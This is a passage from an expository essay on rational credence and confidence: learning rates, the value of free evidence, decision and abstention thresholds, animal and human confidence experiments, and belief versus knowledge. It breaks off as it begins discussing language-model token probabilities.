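Imagine two coins. Someone has tossed the first 1,000 times and got 500 heads. The second comes from a novelty shop, and it could be biased to any degree in either direction. A reasonable person has a credence of 0.5 that each coin will land heads next, and should accept exactly the same bets on a single toss of either. But her credences should respond very differently to the same new tosses. If she starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives these values:

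| Credence in heads on the next toss | Tested coin | Novelty coin |
|---|---|---|
| before any new tosses | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| after one head | 0.5005 | 0.667 |
| after nine heads in ten tosses | 0.504 | 0.833 |

Each new toss changes the credence according to a simple formula, in which the outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

new credence = old credence + (outcome − old credence) / (N + 1)

Here N is the number of tosses her earlier information counts as. Treating every bias as equally likely counts as two tosses, one head and one tail, so N is 2 for the novelty coin and 1,002 for the tested one. The learning rate, 1 / (N + 1), is the share of the gap between expectation and outcome that she closes. It is a third for the novelty coin and about a thousandth for the tested one.

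A firm credence is one that new evidence moves only a little. We can tell how firm a person's credence of 0.5 is from her conditional credences, but not from the number alone. If she supposes that the first new toss lands heads, her credence that the second will too is 0.667 for the novelty coin and 0.5005 for the tested coin. Researchers often measure firmness by the spread of her credences over a coin's possible biases, which has a standard deviation of 0.29 for the novelty coin and 0.016 for the tested one.

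The economist John Maynard Keynes had a related idea, the weight of an argument, which Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes as the amount of relevant evidence in its premises. Weight can increase while certainty decreases. For example, if a clear X-ray lowers a doctor's credence that a patient has pneumonia from 0.8 to 0.5, she has more evidence than before but is less certain what is wrong with the patient.

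Some philosophers think that 0.5 is the wrong response to the novelty coin, because treating every bias as equally likely is a substantial assumption for someone who knows nothing. They would describe her state with a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* presents this approach as a natural way around some difficulties with exact credences. She updates each probability in the set separately by Bayes' rule. If the set contains every starting credence between 0 and 1, each given the weight of two tosses, then nine heads in ten tosses narrow the range to between 0.75 and 0.92.

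The person in that example learns quickly only because each starting credence is worth just two tosses. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines the problem that arises without such a limit. If a person really knows nothing about the coin, the set should arguably also include a starting credence of 0.1 worth a million tosses, which ten new tosses would barely move from 0.1. However much evidence the person gets, the set will contain credences that it barely moves, so the range never narrows and the person never learns anything. Defenders of using a set can exclude such credences, and in practice they should. But the evidence doesn't determine which ones to exclude, and the main reason for using a set was to respect the evidence.

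### Learning when the world can change

If a coin never changes, a person's learning rate only falls as she sees more flips. If somebody may have swapped the coin, a long run of heads should also make her doubt that her old records still apply. Her credence should become less firm and her learning rate should rise, until she has seen enough flips of the new coin for her credence to firm up and her learning rate to fall again.

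*The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning* (Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene, 2015) tested whether people's confidence behaves like this. The researchers gave 18 people long sequences of two sounds or two images, A and B. One hidden probability governed how often A followed B, and another how often B followed A. Both jumped to new values at unpredictable moments. Every 12 to 18 items the sequence paused, and people estimated the probability of the next item on one slider and rated how sure they were of that estimate on another. The researchers compared these reports with an ideal observer, a program that applied Bayes' rule to the same sequence. They defined the program's confidence by how narrowly its probabilities clustered around its best estimate.

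People's estimates closely followed the ideal observer's, and their confidence followed its confidence (p = 0.001). They became more confident as items accumulated after a jump and less confident after items that called for a large revision. They also tracked the two hidden probabilities separately, so someone could be confident about what follows A but unsure about what follows B. People's estimates were more accurate when they were more confident, although this link was weak (p = 0.037).

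People's confidence matches the ideal observer's much less closely than their probability estimates do. In *Brain dynamics for confidence-weighted learning* (Meyniel, 2020), 24 people did a similar task, and their average correlation with the ideal observer was 0.62 for probabilities and 0.23 for confidence. They rated their confidence on a slider from "not at all sure" to "completely sure", so these experiments can show that confidence rises and falls at the right moments, but not that its level is correct.

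These findings look more favourable to the Bayesian account than Adler and Ma's experiments, in which rules of thumb predicted confidence best. Meyniel and colleagues controlled for three quantities that a rule of thumb might use: the number of items since the last jump, the size of the latest revision and the predictability of the sequence. The remaining variation in people's confidence still followed the ideal observer (p = 0.01). This test is less demanding than Adler and Ma's comparison of complete models. The tasks also differ, because Meyniel and colleagues asked people to judge how well they knew a probability rather than whether a single answer was right.

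People who report their confidence sensibly may not use it when they learn. In *Brain networks for confidence weighting and hierarchical inference during probabilistic learning*, Meyniel and Dehaene (2017) used the same 18 people's probability estimates to compare the ideal observer with the delta rule, a classic model of learning in which each new observation moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward it. The ideal observer explained the estimates better, by odds of 19 to 1, even when the delta rule's learning rate was fitted separately to each person, so people evidently do not learn at one fixed rate.

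However, a person's learning rate could vary without her working out when the world had changed. Heilbron and Meyniel (2019), in *Confidence resets reveal hierarchical adaptive learning in humans*, argue that earlier experiments could not rule this out, so they tested it using confidence reports. If two hidden probabilities always jump together, a person who reasons about the jumps should lose confidence in one when she sees good evidence that the other has jumped, even before she has seen anything new about the first. The results support the view that people do reason about the jumps.

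In Meyniel's 2020 experiment, magnetic recordings from the scalp showed a stronger response to unexpected sounds about a fifth of a second after they began. The response was weaker when the ideal observer was more confident in its prediction. This would be expected if the brain revises firm estimates less after a surprise, although a recording cannot show that the response caused the learning.

### What a free test is worth

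People often have to decide whether to seek more evidence. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that they should if it costs nothing. Ramsey had already reached this result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note first published in 1990. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces another early version of the argument to an article Hosiasson published in 1931.

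Take the doctor with a credence of 0.7 in pneumonia, who can prescribe antibiotics or withhold them. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. Without an X-ray she should prescribe, and her expected result is 70. With the X-ray from before, she prescribes if there is a shadow and withholds if there is none:

| | Credence | Best option | Chance that it is right | Contribution |
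|---|---|---|---|---|
| shadow | 0.62 | prescribe | 0.90 | 56 |
| clear | 0.38 | withhold | 0.63 | 24 |

The total is 80, so the free X-ray is worth 10, because a clear result would change what she does. If a blurrier machine were right only 60% of the time in both kinds of patient, a clear result would lower her credence only to 0.61. She would prescribe whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing to the decision.

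The general proof uses the same reasoning. Write u(a, s) for the value of option a in situation s. If she chooses now, her expected result is

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ Cr(s) u(a, s)

If she first learns which result e the test gives, it is

V₁ = Σₑ Cr(e) maxₐ Σₛ Cr(s | e) u(a, s)

Let a* be the option she would choose now. If she ran the test and then chose a* regardless of the result, her expected value would be V₀, because her possible later credences average out to her present ones. But after each result she can pick whichever option is then best, and that option is at least as good as a*. So V₁ cannot be lower than V₀, and it is higher if some result she considers possible would make another option better than a*.

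Evidence can have value even when it can't change a decision. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, distinguishes this epistemic value from practical value. Before any X-ray, the doctor's expected Brier score for pneumonia is 0.21. The good machine would lower it to 0.14, and even the blurry one to 0.203.

The proof depends on several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". "Free" information must involve nothing the person minds, including delay, worry or a spoiled surprise. Looking must not change how well each option would turn out, as it could if a poker player were caught peeking at an opponent's cards. The same options must still be available afterwards. The person must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. Somebody who knows that an alarming but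 unreliable test would make her panic may therefore be right to refuse it.

The evidence does not have to be certain, though. If the doctor sees the X-ray in bad light and becomes only 80% confident that it shows a shadow, she can weight the two results by her confidence, which gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.8. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that free information still never has negative expected value for a person who updates this way.

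When credences are imprecise, meaning that sets of probabilities represent them, evidence can make them less precise. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and a friend offers to tell you whether "heads" and some claim you know nothing about have the same truth value. If you learn that they do, your credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to the whole range you had for the unknown claim. Philosophers call this dilation. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern defend imprecise credences by arguing that a much wider range of theories also allows evidence to leave people with less of an opinion. Even so, someone who expects the friend's answer to make them reluctant to bet on heads might prefer not to hear it. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise credences under the plausible existing rules for choosing with them.

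### Whether people look when they are unsure

People generally have more to gain from checking when they are less confident, and they do check more. Hard questions both lower confidence and produce more mistakes, so it is difficult to show that low confidence is the reason people check. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, separated confidence from accuracy with a colour task that had two kinds of difficulty. In some displays the average colour was close to the boundary, and in others it was clearer but the individual colours varied widely. The 20 participants were equally accurate on both kinds, but they were less confident about the varied displays and asked for more information about them more often. A preregistered repeat with 50 people produced the same result.

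In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), participants judged whether eight shapes were redder or bluer on average. They gained 5 points for a right final answer and lost 5 for a wrong one, and could give up 1 point to see an easier version before giving that answer. A second look was therefore worth taking only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. The 15 people in the analysis took one on 43% of the trials where they could. Lower confidence was associated with more second looks even after the researchers accounted for difficulty, accuracy and speed (a coefficient of −0.08, p = 0.003).

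The experiment did not replicate an important finding of the earlier one, because people's confidence did not differ between the two kinds of medium-difficulty display. They still paid to see the varied displays again more often, so something besides reported confidence must have influenced them, perhaps that they were also slower to answer on those displays. The share of trials on which people looked again ranged from 2% to 94%, and these individual differences were not significantly related to overall confidence or accuracy. Confidence may help to explain which questions a person checks, but not how much checking she thinks is worth paying for.

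Students face the same kind of choice when they decide what to study. Psychologists ask them how likely they are to remember each item (a "judgment of learning"), then record how long they spend on it or whether they choose to study it again. *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning* describes this using Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring one's learning and controlling it. A student may gain more from studying an item she half knows than the one she knows least. If ten more minutes would raise her chance of recalling a hard word from 5% to 10%, but a half-learned one from 50% to 80%, she should spend them on the half-learned word.

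Students' choices also depend on more than their confidence. Schulz, Bröder and colleagues (2026), in *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, had people study 60 words that varied in how concrete and how emotional they were, then choose which to restudy. On average both features affected the choices, but Schulz and colleagues conclude that people combine such cues only to a limited extent when choosing. Asking people about their confidence can also change their choices. According to *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, people choose to restudy more items when they first have to predict their own memory.

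### Correcting confident mistakes

When people learn the right answers to a quiz, they are often more likely to correct errors they made with high confidence than errors they made with low confidence. Butterfield and Metcalfe reported this effect in 2001, and psychologists call it hypercorrection. One might expect the opposite, because firm estimates should move slowly.

*Memory and truth* repeated the finding with 24 people and measured it with gamma, a correlation that depends only on order. Gamma was 0.26 (p = 0.008), which means that when people corrected only one of two errors, and had been more confident in one than the other, the corrected error was the one they had been more confident in about 63% of the time. The experimenters also gave false feedback after some errors. People were again more likely to adopt the false answer when they had been more confident in their error (gamma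 = 0.40), so the effect does not depend on recognising the truth. When people had first answered correctly, confidence had no clear effect on whether they adopted false feedback (gamma = 0.09), but only 16 people contributed to that figure and the differences between conditions were not significant.

Hypercorrection is compatible with the formula for the coins, because confidence in an answer and the firmness of an estimate affect different parts of it. Feedback from an experimenter is close to conclusive, so a person who is 90% sure of a wrong answer and one who is 50% sure should both give up nearly all their credence in it, and the first has a larger gap to close. The larger gap does not explain why she remembers the correction better later. Surprise is a plausible reason, since people tend to pay attention when something they were sure of turns out to be false.

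Weaker evidence can have the opposite effect. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) showed people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether it was drifting left or right and how confident they were. People then saw a second cloud before giving a final answer. The second cloud always moved the same way as the first, so anyone whose first answer was wrong had good reason to change it. To raise confidence without improving accuracy, the researchers increased the share of dots moving the wrong way from 5% to 15% and added enough dots moving the right way to compensate.

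Among 28 people, the extra dots raised confidence by only 2.4 percentage points (d = 0.21), while accuracy did not measurably change. People whose confidence rose more also showed a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (r = −0.69), and the correlation appeared again in two further groups of 23 and 25 people. But this is a correlation between individuals, and the extra dots lowered some people's confidence. Some unmeasured difference between people could have made the dots affect both confidence and changes of mind more strongly in some of them.

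It can be rational to change one's mind more slowly when confident, because a person with stronger evidence from the first cloud should need more from the second to overturn it. Rollwage and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. Confidence could move the starting point towards the first answer, which may be reasonable, or change how fast new evidence accumulates. The best-fitting model included both effects, and the effect on accumulation speed was larger. In brain recordings from the 25 people in the third group, evidence against the first answer barely registered after a high-confidence choice, while evidence for it registered more strongly.

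This second effect violates Bayes' rule. A doctor who is already confident of pneumonia should start from higher odds, but a clear X-ray should divide those odds by 4 whatever they are. If she also treats the X-ray as weaker evidence because she is confident, she counts her earlier evidence twice. The slow learning rate for a well-tested coin is different because it applies equally to heads and tails, whereas the people watching the dots mainly discounted evidence against their own judgments. The bias could be useful where new evidence is often misleading, as Rollwage and colleagues point out, but in this task it could only lower people's scores.

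People can also protect an opinion by choosing what to look at, as the title of *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* suggests. A little knowledge may stop them looking for more. In a diagnosis experiment in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people given a small amount of information about a disease asked for more information 15 percentage points less often than people given none, and 22 points less often than people given a lot. Direct evidence on how distorted confidence affects people's searching is still scarce, as *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* acknowledges. Much of the research that *Thinking without knowing* reviews is about how much people think they know. For example, home buyers who rated their own knowledge highly were less likely to use a website about mortgages, though some of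 them may have been right that they didn't need it.

An overconfident person can pass up useful evidence even if she applies Bayes' rule perfectly. Suppose that 70 in 100 of a doctor's patients have pneumonia, but she has a credence of 0.95 for each of them. A clear X-ray would lower her credence only to 0.83, so she would prescribe antibiotics whatever it showed, and she calculates that the test is worthless. Yet if she withheld antibiotics from patients with clear X-rays, she would treat 80 of the 100 correctly instead of 70. Without the X-rays, she also doesn't see how many are clear, which might have shown her that her confidence was too high. Many of the patients who never had pneumonia will get better anyway, and she may think she cured them.

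## How credences turn into decisions

In the X-ray example, giving antibiotics to a patient without pneumonia was as bad as withholding them from a patient with it, so the doctor could do whatever was more likely to be right. Usually, though, one mistake is worse than the other. Untreated pneumonia can kill, while a needless course of antibiotics usually causes nothing worse than an upset stomach. A doctor may therefore be right to prescribe antibiotics even when she thinks her patient probably does not have pneumonia.

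### Expected utility

According to the standard theory of rational choice, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ Cr(s) × u(a, s)

As before, u(a, s) is the value of option a in situation s. Suppose the doctor's credence in pneumonia is 0.2, and she counts a needless course of antibiotics as a loss of 10 and untreated pneumonia as a loss of 90.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Expected utility |
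|---|---|---|---|
| prescribe | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| withhold | −90 | 0 | −18 |

She should prescribe. The two options have equal expected losses when 90p = 10(1 − p), or p = 0.1. This is her decision threshold, the credence above which acting has a better expected result than not acting. In general, the threshold is c / (b + c), where c is the loss from acting needlessly and b is the loss from failing to act when action is needed. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

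With these losses, she should prescribe the same antibiotics whether her credence in pneumonia is 0.2 or 0.95. A doctor who considered needless antibiotics as bad as untreated pneumonia would have a threshold of 0.5, so she would withhold antibiotics at 0.2.

### When to answer and when to abstain

The same reasoning gives a rule for when to answer a question and when to say "I don't know". Suppose a quiz awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts L points for a wrong answer. If p is a person's credence in her best answer, she expects p − (1 − p)L points from giving it. She should answer when this is at least zero:

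p − (1 − p)L ≥ 0
p(1 + L) ≥ L
p ≥ L / (1 + L)

For someone with a credence of 0.7 in her answer, four different penalties work out like this:

| Penalty L | Threshold | Expected points from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 | abstain |
| 99 | 0.99 | −29 | abstain |

With a penalty of 99, one wrong answer cancels 99 right ones. If there is no penalty, a guess never scores less than "I don't know", and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right. Many exams and many of the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models have no penalty. A student who knows nothing about 100 four-option questions should therefore answer all of them, because she can expect to gain 25 points by guessing. Deducting a third of a point for each error would remove this gain, because the threshold would then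 be 0.25, the chance that a blind guess is right.

The rule only works well for people whose confidence is roughly calibrated. Suppose a student is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, but only 65 are right. With a penalty of 3, she answers them all and expects to score 80 − 60 = 20 points, but she gets 65 − 105 = −40, which is worse than the 0 she would have scored by leaving every question blank. With a penalty of 1, the same overconfidence would do no harm, because 0.65 and 0.80 are both above the threshold of 0.5 and she should answer in either case.

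If abstaining earns r points, the threshold becomes (r + L) / (1 + L). For example, if abstaining earns 0.8 points and a wrong answer loses nothing, the threshold is 0.8.

### Confidence first, then a threshold

Credences and payoffs enter this rule separately. According to the two-stage account of confidence and choice, the brain also keeps them separate. A person or animal first estimates how likely its answer is to be right, then compares that estimate with a threshold that depends on the stakes. If this is correct, a heavier penalty should make people abstain more often without making them less confident, and damage to one part of the brain might disturb their use of confidence without making their answers less accurate. Alternatively, an animal might learn from experience which action brings the most reward after each sight or smell, without ever estimating its chance of being right.

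Rats can show how confident they are in a decision by how long they will wait for a reward. Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Correlates, Computation and Behavioural Impact of Decision Confidence*, trained rats to sort smells into two categories and made the task harder by using smells near the boundary between them. Many neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired as mathematical models of confidence predicted. When the reward was delayed, the rats were more willing to wait on trials where a model implied higher confidence.

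A later experiment used waiting time as a graded measure of confidence. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, gave ten rats mixtures of two odours, and each rat went to a port on the left or right depending on which odour seemed stronger. After a correct choice, a drop of water arrived after an unpredictable delay of half a second to eight seconds. After a wrong choice, the rat got no water and no signal that it was wrong, so it had to decide when to give up. The researchers also withheld the water after 10–15% of correct choices to measure how long a rat would wait when it was right.

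A rat that has waited several seconds without water has growing reason to think that none is coming. It should leave when the rate at which it expects water falls below what it could earn by starting a new trial. Lak and colleagues derived the best waiting time from this:

T = τ ln[ C / (1 − C) × (1 − kτ) / (kτ) ]

C is the rat's confidence that it chose correctly, τ describes the spread of the delays (1.5 seconds here), and k is the average number of drops per second it earns in the session. If a rat earns a drop every 7.5 seconds, it should wait about 2.7 seconds when it is 60% confident and 5.4 seconds when it is 90% confident. Below 20%, it should leave at once. Each doubling of the odds of being right, C / (1 − C), adds about one second to the best waiting time.

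The rats behaved much as this model predicts. Their choices were more accurate on trials where they waited longer, even when the odour mixture was the same. After correct choices they waited longer when the mixture was easy than when it was hard, but after errors they waited longer when it was hard. A rat gets an easy mixture such as 80:20 wrong only when noise in its sense of smell pushes its impression across the boundary. The impression usually lands just on the wrong side, so the smell seems like a close call and the rat doesn't wait as long. If the rats had only learned which mixtures were easy, they would have waited equally long after right and wrong choices about the same mixture.

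Lak and colleagues then temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex. The rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting no longer properly reflected their confidence. This is good evidence that choosing and using confidence are partly separate, as the two-stage account requires. It does not show which stage the silencing disrupted, because a rat would behave much the same whether it had lost its sense of confidence or could no longer turn that confidence into a waiting time. Joo, Liang and colleagues (2021) found in *Rats use memory confidence to guide decisions* that rats can do something similar with confidence in their memories.

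### What opting out can show

Monkeys can show their confidence by declining a gamble. In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) had two monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, then look towards one of two targets to report which way the dots were drifting. The monkeys got a drink for a correct answer and a short time-out for a wrong one. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had gone, and looking at it always earned a drink about 80% as large. The monkeys didn't know beforehand when they would get this option, so they had to decide on the dots' direction on every trial.

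The monkeys took the smaller drink more often when few dots moved together or when the display was brief. They could have done this just by learning that they often got such displays wrong. But when they were offered the smaller drink and turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials without the offer, at almost every level of difficulty. Suppose a monkey is right on 70% of trials with a certain kind of display. If it opted out of these trials at random, it would still be right on 70% of the rest. It can only do better by opting out when its own impression is weak. The monkeys were more accurate after turning down the offer even when the experimenters replayed exactly the same dots, so they must have been responding partly to something that varied inside them.

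Kiani and Shadlen explained this with a model in which evidence for one direction or the other builds up until it reaches a limit or the dots disappear. Together, the amount of evidence and the time it took to build up imply a probability of being right. In the model, the monkey opts out when this probability is below a fixed level. The researchers fitted the model's three adjustable numbers to how often the monkeys opted out and how accurate they were when they weren't offered that option. The model then closely predicted the monkeys' accuracy on trials where they were offered the option but declined it (R² = 0.95).

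The researchers also recorded from 70 neurons in the parietal cortex whose activity was already known to track such decisions. The neurons fired at a high rate before one answer and a low rate before the other. On trials where the monkey later opted out, they fired at a rate in between, even before the third target appeared. The activity of another 19 neurons, which responded to that target's location, did not predict the monkey's choice until the target was on the screen. So the monkeys do not seem to have treated the task as a choice among three options from the start. This again fits the two-stage account, although the third target appeared so late that they had little chance to do anything else. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal*, later found that neurons in the same area carry information about whether a choice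 is correct shortly before the monkey reports it.

Opting out is still a crude measure of confidence. A monkey that takes the smaller drink may be very unsure about the dots, or it may be moderately sure and not care much about the difference between the drinks. By the formula for abstaining, its threshold should be a little above 0.8, since the time-out makes an error slightly worse than nothing. But this assumes that a drink 80% as large is worth 80% as much to a monkey, and nobody knows whether it is. Kiani and Shadlen also adjusted the drink until the monkeys took it on nearly half the trials. We can therefore infer little about the absolute level of a monkey's confidence from how often it opts out, but a good deal about its confidence from how its opting out varies from trial to trial.

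A monkey that opts out also gives no answer about the dots, so nobody can check whether it would have been right. Lak and colleagues therefore preferred waiting times, because a waiting rat has already made its choice. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision*, a later study that reproduced the monkeys' behaviour, treats opting out as a prediction of accuracy based on the evidence gathered in that trial. It rejects the alternative that the monkeys opted out only when their attention had lapsed, which would also make them more accurate on the remaining trials. Kiani and Shadlen's model supports this conclusion, because it predicts the pattern without including lapses of attention.

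A monkey could produce these results without thinking "I might be wrong". Kiani and Shadlen point out that it could learn, by ordinary association, how often a drink follows each state of its decision neurons. They offer this as a low-level explanation that makes metacognition unnecessary in their task, but they don't rule out that an animal might also be aware of its uncertainty. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial neural network trained by reinforcement on a similar task with an option to opt out, which also came to represent its choice and its confidence with a single quantity. This makes the associative explanation more credible. It also makes the distinction between association and metacognition less important for decisions, because an animal can compare a learned signal that tracks its chance of being right with a threshold whether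 or not it knows what the signal represents.

### Why people also believe things outright

People need flat beliefs as well as credences and stakes, because in practice they can't work out the odds on everything that bears on a decision. Before treating a patient, a doctor could in principle assign a credence to the claim that the thermometer works, that the laboratory has not swapped two blood samples, that the patient gave his real age, and so on. Twenty such claims, each true or false, make 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 combinations, and the formula for expected utility requires a credence and a value for each combination. The doctor instead takes nearly all of the claims as settled and works out the odds only for the one or two that are in doubt.

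On this view, believing something means roughly being ready to take it for granted when reasoning, and belief is useful because it makes reasoning manageable. This view explains why people sometimes suspend a belief without learning anything new. For example, a nurse who believes that a patient has blood type O will use that belief when filling in a form, but she will check the patient's blood type before a transfusion.

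A simpler proposal is that belief is just a high credence. Richard Foley defended this view. Under the rule for rational belief that comes with it, which Silva sets out in *The Lockean Thesis*, it is rational to believe a claim if and only if it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it. Foley named the rule after John Locke, whose remarks hinted at it. The rule doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. Most philosophers agree that the cut-off is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, but they disagree about whether it is the same in all contexts.

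The lottery paradox is a problem for the Lockean thesis. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, a credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose is surely high enough for belief, and the same goes for every other ticket. If it is also rational to believe whatever one's rational beliefs jointly imply, it is rational to believe that all the tickets will lose. But everyone knows that one will win. Raising the cut-off to 0.9999 does not help, because the same problem appears in a lottery with 100,000 tickets.

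In the preface paradox, an author has carefully checked each of the 1,000 statements in her book and believes them all. But she knows that careful authors make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book surely contains an error. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. If the statements are independent and she has a credence of 0.999 in each, her credence that all are true should be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Her position is less absurd than the lottery player's, because her book might be free of errors, whereas one of the lottery tickets must win.

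Many philosophers respond by giving up the principle that a person may believe the conjunction of everything she rationally believes. The reason, as Silva explains, is that small risks add up. If twelve independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.28, and it would be odd to believe something much more likely to be false than true. But the principle is hard to abandon completely if the point of belief is to simplify reasoning. A doctor who takes five claims for granted while planning a treatment is in effect taking their conjunction for granted. This is harmless if each claim has a credence of 0.999, since the conjunction then has a credence of about 0.995, but it would be reckless with a thousand such claims. Belief seems to simplify reasoning for one task at a time, and the paradoxes arise when someone combines all these simplifications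 and asks whether they could all be true.

The Lockean thesis has another problem, which giving up conjunctions does not solve. Most people would say they believe they locked the front door this morning, although such memories are surely wrong more than once in a thousand times. Many of the same people would not say they believe their lottery ticket will lose, only that it almost certainly will. If belief depended only on credence, they should be more willing to believe that the ticket will lose than that they locked the door. In what Silva calls the problem of merely statistical evidence, very high odds seem to justify confidence without always justifying belief. Those who hold that belief and credence are different attitudes can readily explain this. Someone like Clarke, who treats belief as a special case of credence, could require a credence of 1 for belief, but would then have to explain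 how people can be fully confident of so many things and still refuse most bets on them.

### Whether acting on a claim requires knowing it

Some philosophers think credence is the wrong starting point for action too. Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, begin with how people criticise each other. If Hannah follows a hunch down the wrong street while looking for a restaurant, Sarah can say that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't *know* the restaurant was there. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent, even if he was very confident and the needle turns out to be safe. In such cases, people rarely complain that someone's credence was too low.

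Hawthorne and Stanley's best-known example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers a ticket holder one cent for her ticket. She reasons that she will lose, so she will get nothing if she keeps the ticket, so she should take the cent. This reasoning is absurd, although its first step is almost certainly true. Hawthorne and Stanley argue that it fails because she does not know that she will lose. They propose that a person should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Knowing it is also enough when the best option would be different if the claim were false.

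Hawthorne and Stanley do not reject expected utility theory. A driver at a fork who thinks the restaurant is somewhat more likely to be on the left may be right to turn left. They say his proper reason is that the restaurant is more likely to be there, which he can know, for instance because three of the five people he asked pointed that way. His reason is not that the restaurant is on the left, because he does not know that. The probabilities in their version of the theory are those that a person's total knowledge supports, so anything the person knows has a probability of 1.

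That last step has an awkward consequence, because if what a person knows has a probability of 1, someone who knows that the bank is open on Saturdays should bet her house on it to win a penny. Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that she could stop knowing it when the stakes rise. Suppose she is deciding on Friday whether to wait until Saturday to go to the bank. She may know that the bank will be open if little depends on it, but may not know it if she will lose her home unless she gets there before Monday, even though she has learned nothing new about its opening hours. On their account, this also explains why she ought to go on Friday when the stakes are high.

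A defender of credences can explain the same behaviour without saying that knowledge depends on the stakes. Suppose a customer's credence that the bank opens on Saturday is 0.95 throughout, and that standing in Friday's queue means a loss of 1. If finding the bank closed would mean a loss of 10, waiting until Saturday has an expected loss of 0.5, so she should wait. If it would mean a loss of 1,000, waiting has an expected loss of 50, so she should join the queue. The higher stakes raise the credence she needs to justify waiting, but her own credence stays the same. This seems more natural than the rival account, on which her neighbour in the queue, who has read the same leaflet but has no deadline, knows that the bank opens on Saturday while she does not.

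Credences explain the lottery case just as easily. The ticket holder rounds 0.9999 up to 1, and the 0.0001 she discards is worth 50 cents, fifty times the buyer's offer. In Hawthorne and Stanley's subtler example, someone sells a ticket worth two dollars for five because she is sure she will lose. She does the right thing for a bad reason, and they rightly insist that a theory of action should account for this. But a defender of credences can say that she ignored her chance of winning, and that ignoring it made no difference at five dollars but would have cost her money if she had sold for less than two.

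Hawthorne and Stanley admit that appealing to stakes does not solve the knowledge account's problem with small bets at extreme odds. If the account relied on changing stakes alone, a person would have to risk three dollars to win a million-millionth of a penny on anything she knows. They reply that Bayesians have a similar problem, since a person who is certain that she feels cold should bet other people's lives on it for a cent. A Bayesian can avoid this by being slightly less than certain of such things, but someone who has tied knowledge to a probability of 1 cannot. Hawthorne and Stanley also suggest that a person can be right to take such a bet and still reveal a dangerous habit, because she would take it just as readily when she only seemed to know. The distinction is sensible, but the danger of the habit seems to be a reason not to take the bet.

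Animals are a harder case for the knowledge account than Hawthorne and Stanley allow. They consider the objection that creatures without a concept of chance can still act on partial beliefs. They answer that such a creature could act on known facts that make something likely, much as the driver could act on what the five people told him. They also doubt that any such creature acts for reasons. But the same dots led the monkeys to gamble on one trial and opt out on another, and it is hard to say which fact they knew each time. It would have to be a fact about how strongly the dots seemed to be moving, and that fact would then guide the monkeys' choice in the way a credence would.

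The knowledge account fits better with how people hold each other responsible. A prison guard who shoots a man on a baseless hunch that he is escaping has done something terrible, even if the guard's credence was 0.99 and the man *was* escaping. A theory that accepts whatever credences people have gives no grounds for condemning him. To condemn him, its defenders have to add that credences should be based on evidence. Most of them believe this anyway, and it brings their view close to using the same probabilities as Hawthorne and Stanley. The remaining disagreement is mainly about the word "know". Hawthorne and Stanley remark that in everyday life, a person who does not know something rarely has evidence that puts its probability very near 1. "You didn't know the needle was safe" may then be a convenient way of saying that the doctor's evidence fell short of the threshold, without having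 to put a number on either.

One of their cases is hard to translate this way. Hannah's husband Mordechai goes missing in a war, and after five years she reasonably concludes that he is dead and marries again. He comes home and complains that she should not have remarried without knowing. The great harm to him could justify a very high threshold, but that would explain his complaint only if her evidence fell below it, and after enough years of silence it presumably would not. A defender of credences then has to say that Hannah chose rationally and that Mordechai may still have a grievance. Both can be true, since people can wrong each other by taking risks that were worth taking.

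## From next-token probabilities to probabilities of claims

To get probabilities of claims from a language model, we need to know what its token probabilities estimate, and then collect the many wordings that express the same claim.

### What next-token training rewards

Suppose that, of all the texts that begin in a certain way, a share q(t) continue with token t, and that the model gives this token a probability of p(t). With the training penalty of −log p for each token, the average penalty is

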